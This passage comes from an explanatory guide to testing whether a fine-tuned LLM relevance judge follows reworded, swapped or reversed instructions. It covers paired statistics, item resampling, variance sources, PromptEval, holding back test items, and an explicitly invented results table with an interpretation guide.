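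Using the same items in every condition makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the first label swap flips 158 of 200 answers before fine-tuning and 60 afterwards, a difference of 49 percentage points, with 104 items flipping only before fine-tuning and six only afterwards. The standard error of the difference is then 3.9 points, compared with 4.3 if the evaluator had used separate sets of items. As Kaplan explains, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 11 points here. The test could easily miss a much smaller effect of fine-tuning.

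The ten rewordings produce 2,000 answers, but these are not independent, because an item whose answer changes under one wording may well change under others. The evaluator should therefore resample whole items by drawing 200 at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all the answers to each, recalculating the rate, and doing this thousands of times. Kaplan resampled whole questions with all their paraphrases for the same reason. With a stability rate of 97 percent, treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points, but the correct value could be as high as 1.2. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals for paired and grouped results.

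### How many instructions

Testing more items does not make up for having too few instructions. Suppose the five label swaps without "not" produce flip rates of 14, 22, 30, 38 and 46 percent. The average is again 30 percent, but the standard error across instructions is 5.7 points. With only five instructions, the 95 percent interval is about 16 points either way, even before allowing for the choice of items, so testing 2,000 items would hardly narrow it.

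Messing's formula for the variance of an average score shows why. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{instruction}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}$$

for *N* items, *V* instructions and *R* repeated runs. The terms measure differences between items, differences between instructions, the tendency of some instructions to suit some items, and variation between identical runs. Only more instructions reduce the second term.

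The best balance depends on the test. When Messing applied the method to MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts, and differences between questions mattered far more. In a safety test, the choice of judge model accounted for 44 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. An evaluator can use a small pilot to find the largest source of variation before running the full test.

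Adding new items or prompts often improves an average more than repeating runs does. On MMLU, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as Messing's recommended plan with the same number of calls. Repeats are more useful when the result for each item matters. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a model refused harmful requests. A single run agreed with the majority of 20 runs on 92.5 percent of prompts, and the majority of three runs agreed with it on about 95 percent.

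### Estimating results for many prompts

Ten rewordings are a small sample of what users might write. Testing 100 would take 20,000 answers on the same 200 items. PromptEval, a method from Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the full set of results from a small part of it. In its basic form, the probability of a correct answer to item *j* under prompt *i* is

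$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where θᵢ measures how well the prompt works and βⱼ how difficult the item is. With θ = 1, the probability is 0.73 for an item with β = 0 and 0.27 for one with β = 2.

The evaluator spreads a limited number of runs evenly over the prompts and items, then fits θ and β to the results. The evaluator uses the fitted formula to predict the missing results and combines them with the observed ones to estimate accuracy for every prompt. These estimates give the median accuracy and the accuracy under the worst 5 percent of prompts. More elaborate versions use features of the prompts, such as line breaks, to share information between similar prompts.

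On MMLU, Polo and colleagues estimated results for 100 templates using about as many evaluations as testing two in full. The median was easy to estimate, but the extremes needed more data, so the method is least precise for the worst prompts. They also found that accuracy on a single subject often differed by about 10 points between the best and worst templates, but the differences were small when averaged over all subjects. Such averaging may partly explain why the four prompts in Messing's experiment looked similar.

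PromptEval is useful for estimating average accuracy under each rewording, but not the stability rate. Its basic formula assumes that items have the same order of difficulty under every prompt, so it cannot represent a judge that gets different passages wrong under different wordings. Reversals need a separate analysis because they can change which items are difficult. PromptEval also needs a set of prompts that someone has already checked.

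### Keeping part of the test private

If the evaluator publishes all the instructions, developers may train on them, and a good score may then show only that the model has learned those particular edits. The evaluator should keep some instructions unpublished and out of all training data, including the second judge's.

The evaluator should withhold a whole kind of edit, not just a few paraphrases of a published instruction. The company might publish the label swaps, for example, but keep the remapping to numbers and the price criterion private. Qiu ran into a similar issue with overlap when dividing mathematics problems into a pilot set and a test set. At first, the division kept versions of the same problem from appearing in both sets at the same level of difficulty, but not at different levels, so most of the original questions in the pilot also appeared in the test set.

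### Results for the relevance judge

| Test | Before fine-tuning | One fixed instruction | Varied label meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction repeated: same answer | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Ten rewordings: same answer | 89 | 97 | 96 |
| Five label swaps: right by new instruction | 77 | 30 | 93 |
| Five label swaps: right by old instruction | 20 | 67 | 5 |
| Five label swaps: not a permitted answer | 3 | 3 | 2 |
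| Three reversals with "not": right by new instruction | 62 | 26 | 88 |
| New symbols: right by new instruction | 90 | 41 | 94 |
| New symbols: right by old instruction | 4 | 55 | 1 |
| No instruction: usual label | 22 | 96 | 60 |

*Invented percentages of the 200 items, averaged over the instructions in each row.*

The judge trained on one fixed instruction is the most stable under rewording, but it follows the label swaps on only 30 percent of items. Most of its other answers are right by the old instruction, so it mostly seems to be applying the old rule rather than getting confused. Under the first swap, 33 of the 60 flips were on relevant passages and 27 on irrelevant ones, which rules out a simple shift towards one label. When asked directly how to apply the swapped rule, the judge was right 96 times out of 100.

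Fine-tuning probably caused most of the failure, since the model followed the swaps on 77 percent of items before fine-tuning. The judge trained with varied label meanings reached 93 percent, so fine-tuning on these passages does not have to cause this failure. Negation caused some additional errors in all three models, but it cannot explain the low score on the swaps worded without "not".

The 30 percent result is mixed by the limits set in advance. If the judge were only fitting a template, the swap would have left the probabilities unchanged, but it lowered the probability of the old answers. The new rule therefore has some effect, though the judge still usually gives the answers it learned in training. The company can safely tidy the instruction's wording for clear cases like these, but it should retrain the judge before changing what the labels mean.

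### Reading the results and their limits

Passing a test shows only that a model can handle the edits and items in that test. The judge trained with varied meanings may have learned to look up each label's definition, but it may still ignore a new criterion, such as whether a passage mentions a price. The models in the card game had a similar limitation with card values outside their training range.

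The rewordings are also only a sample. If one language model drafted all of them, they may share a style that real users don't write in. Adding instructions written by the people who will maintain the judge would help, as would edits from past versions of the company's prompts. Human checks reduce the risk that a rewording has changed the request, but people can miss a difference that affects only rare inputs. The evaluator should therefore read the items on which answers changed before counting the changes as errors.

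The table below assumes that repeated runs are steady and that the model gives mostly permitted answers unless stated otherwise.

| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Stable under rewording and flips correctly under reversal | The model uses the parts of the instruction that the test changed, at least on items like these |
| Stable, rarely flips, and can apply the new rule when asked plainly | Template fitting, or a habit that outweighs the instruction; the probabilities can help show which |
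| Stable, rarely flips, and cannot apply the new rule when asked plainly | The new task may be too difficult, so the test does not show whether the model ignored the instruction |
| Unstable under rewording but flips much more often under reversal | The model uses the instruction's meaning but is over-sensitive to its wording |
| Unstable under rewording and rarely flips correctly | The model makes both errors |
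| Changes equally often under rewording and reversal | The model reacts to the edit but shows no sign of using its meaning |
| Flips but wrongly, with an answer that neither instruction supports | The model notices the change but cannot do the new task or write the answer in the required form |
| Flips mostly towards one label | The edit may have made that label more likely without the model following the new rule |
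| Flips correctly except when the instruction contains "not" | The model has trouble with negation but uses other parts of the instruction |
| Varies as much when the same prompt is repeated | Random variation may explain the changes, so the evaluator needs more runs or different settings |
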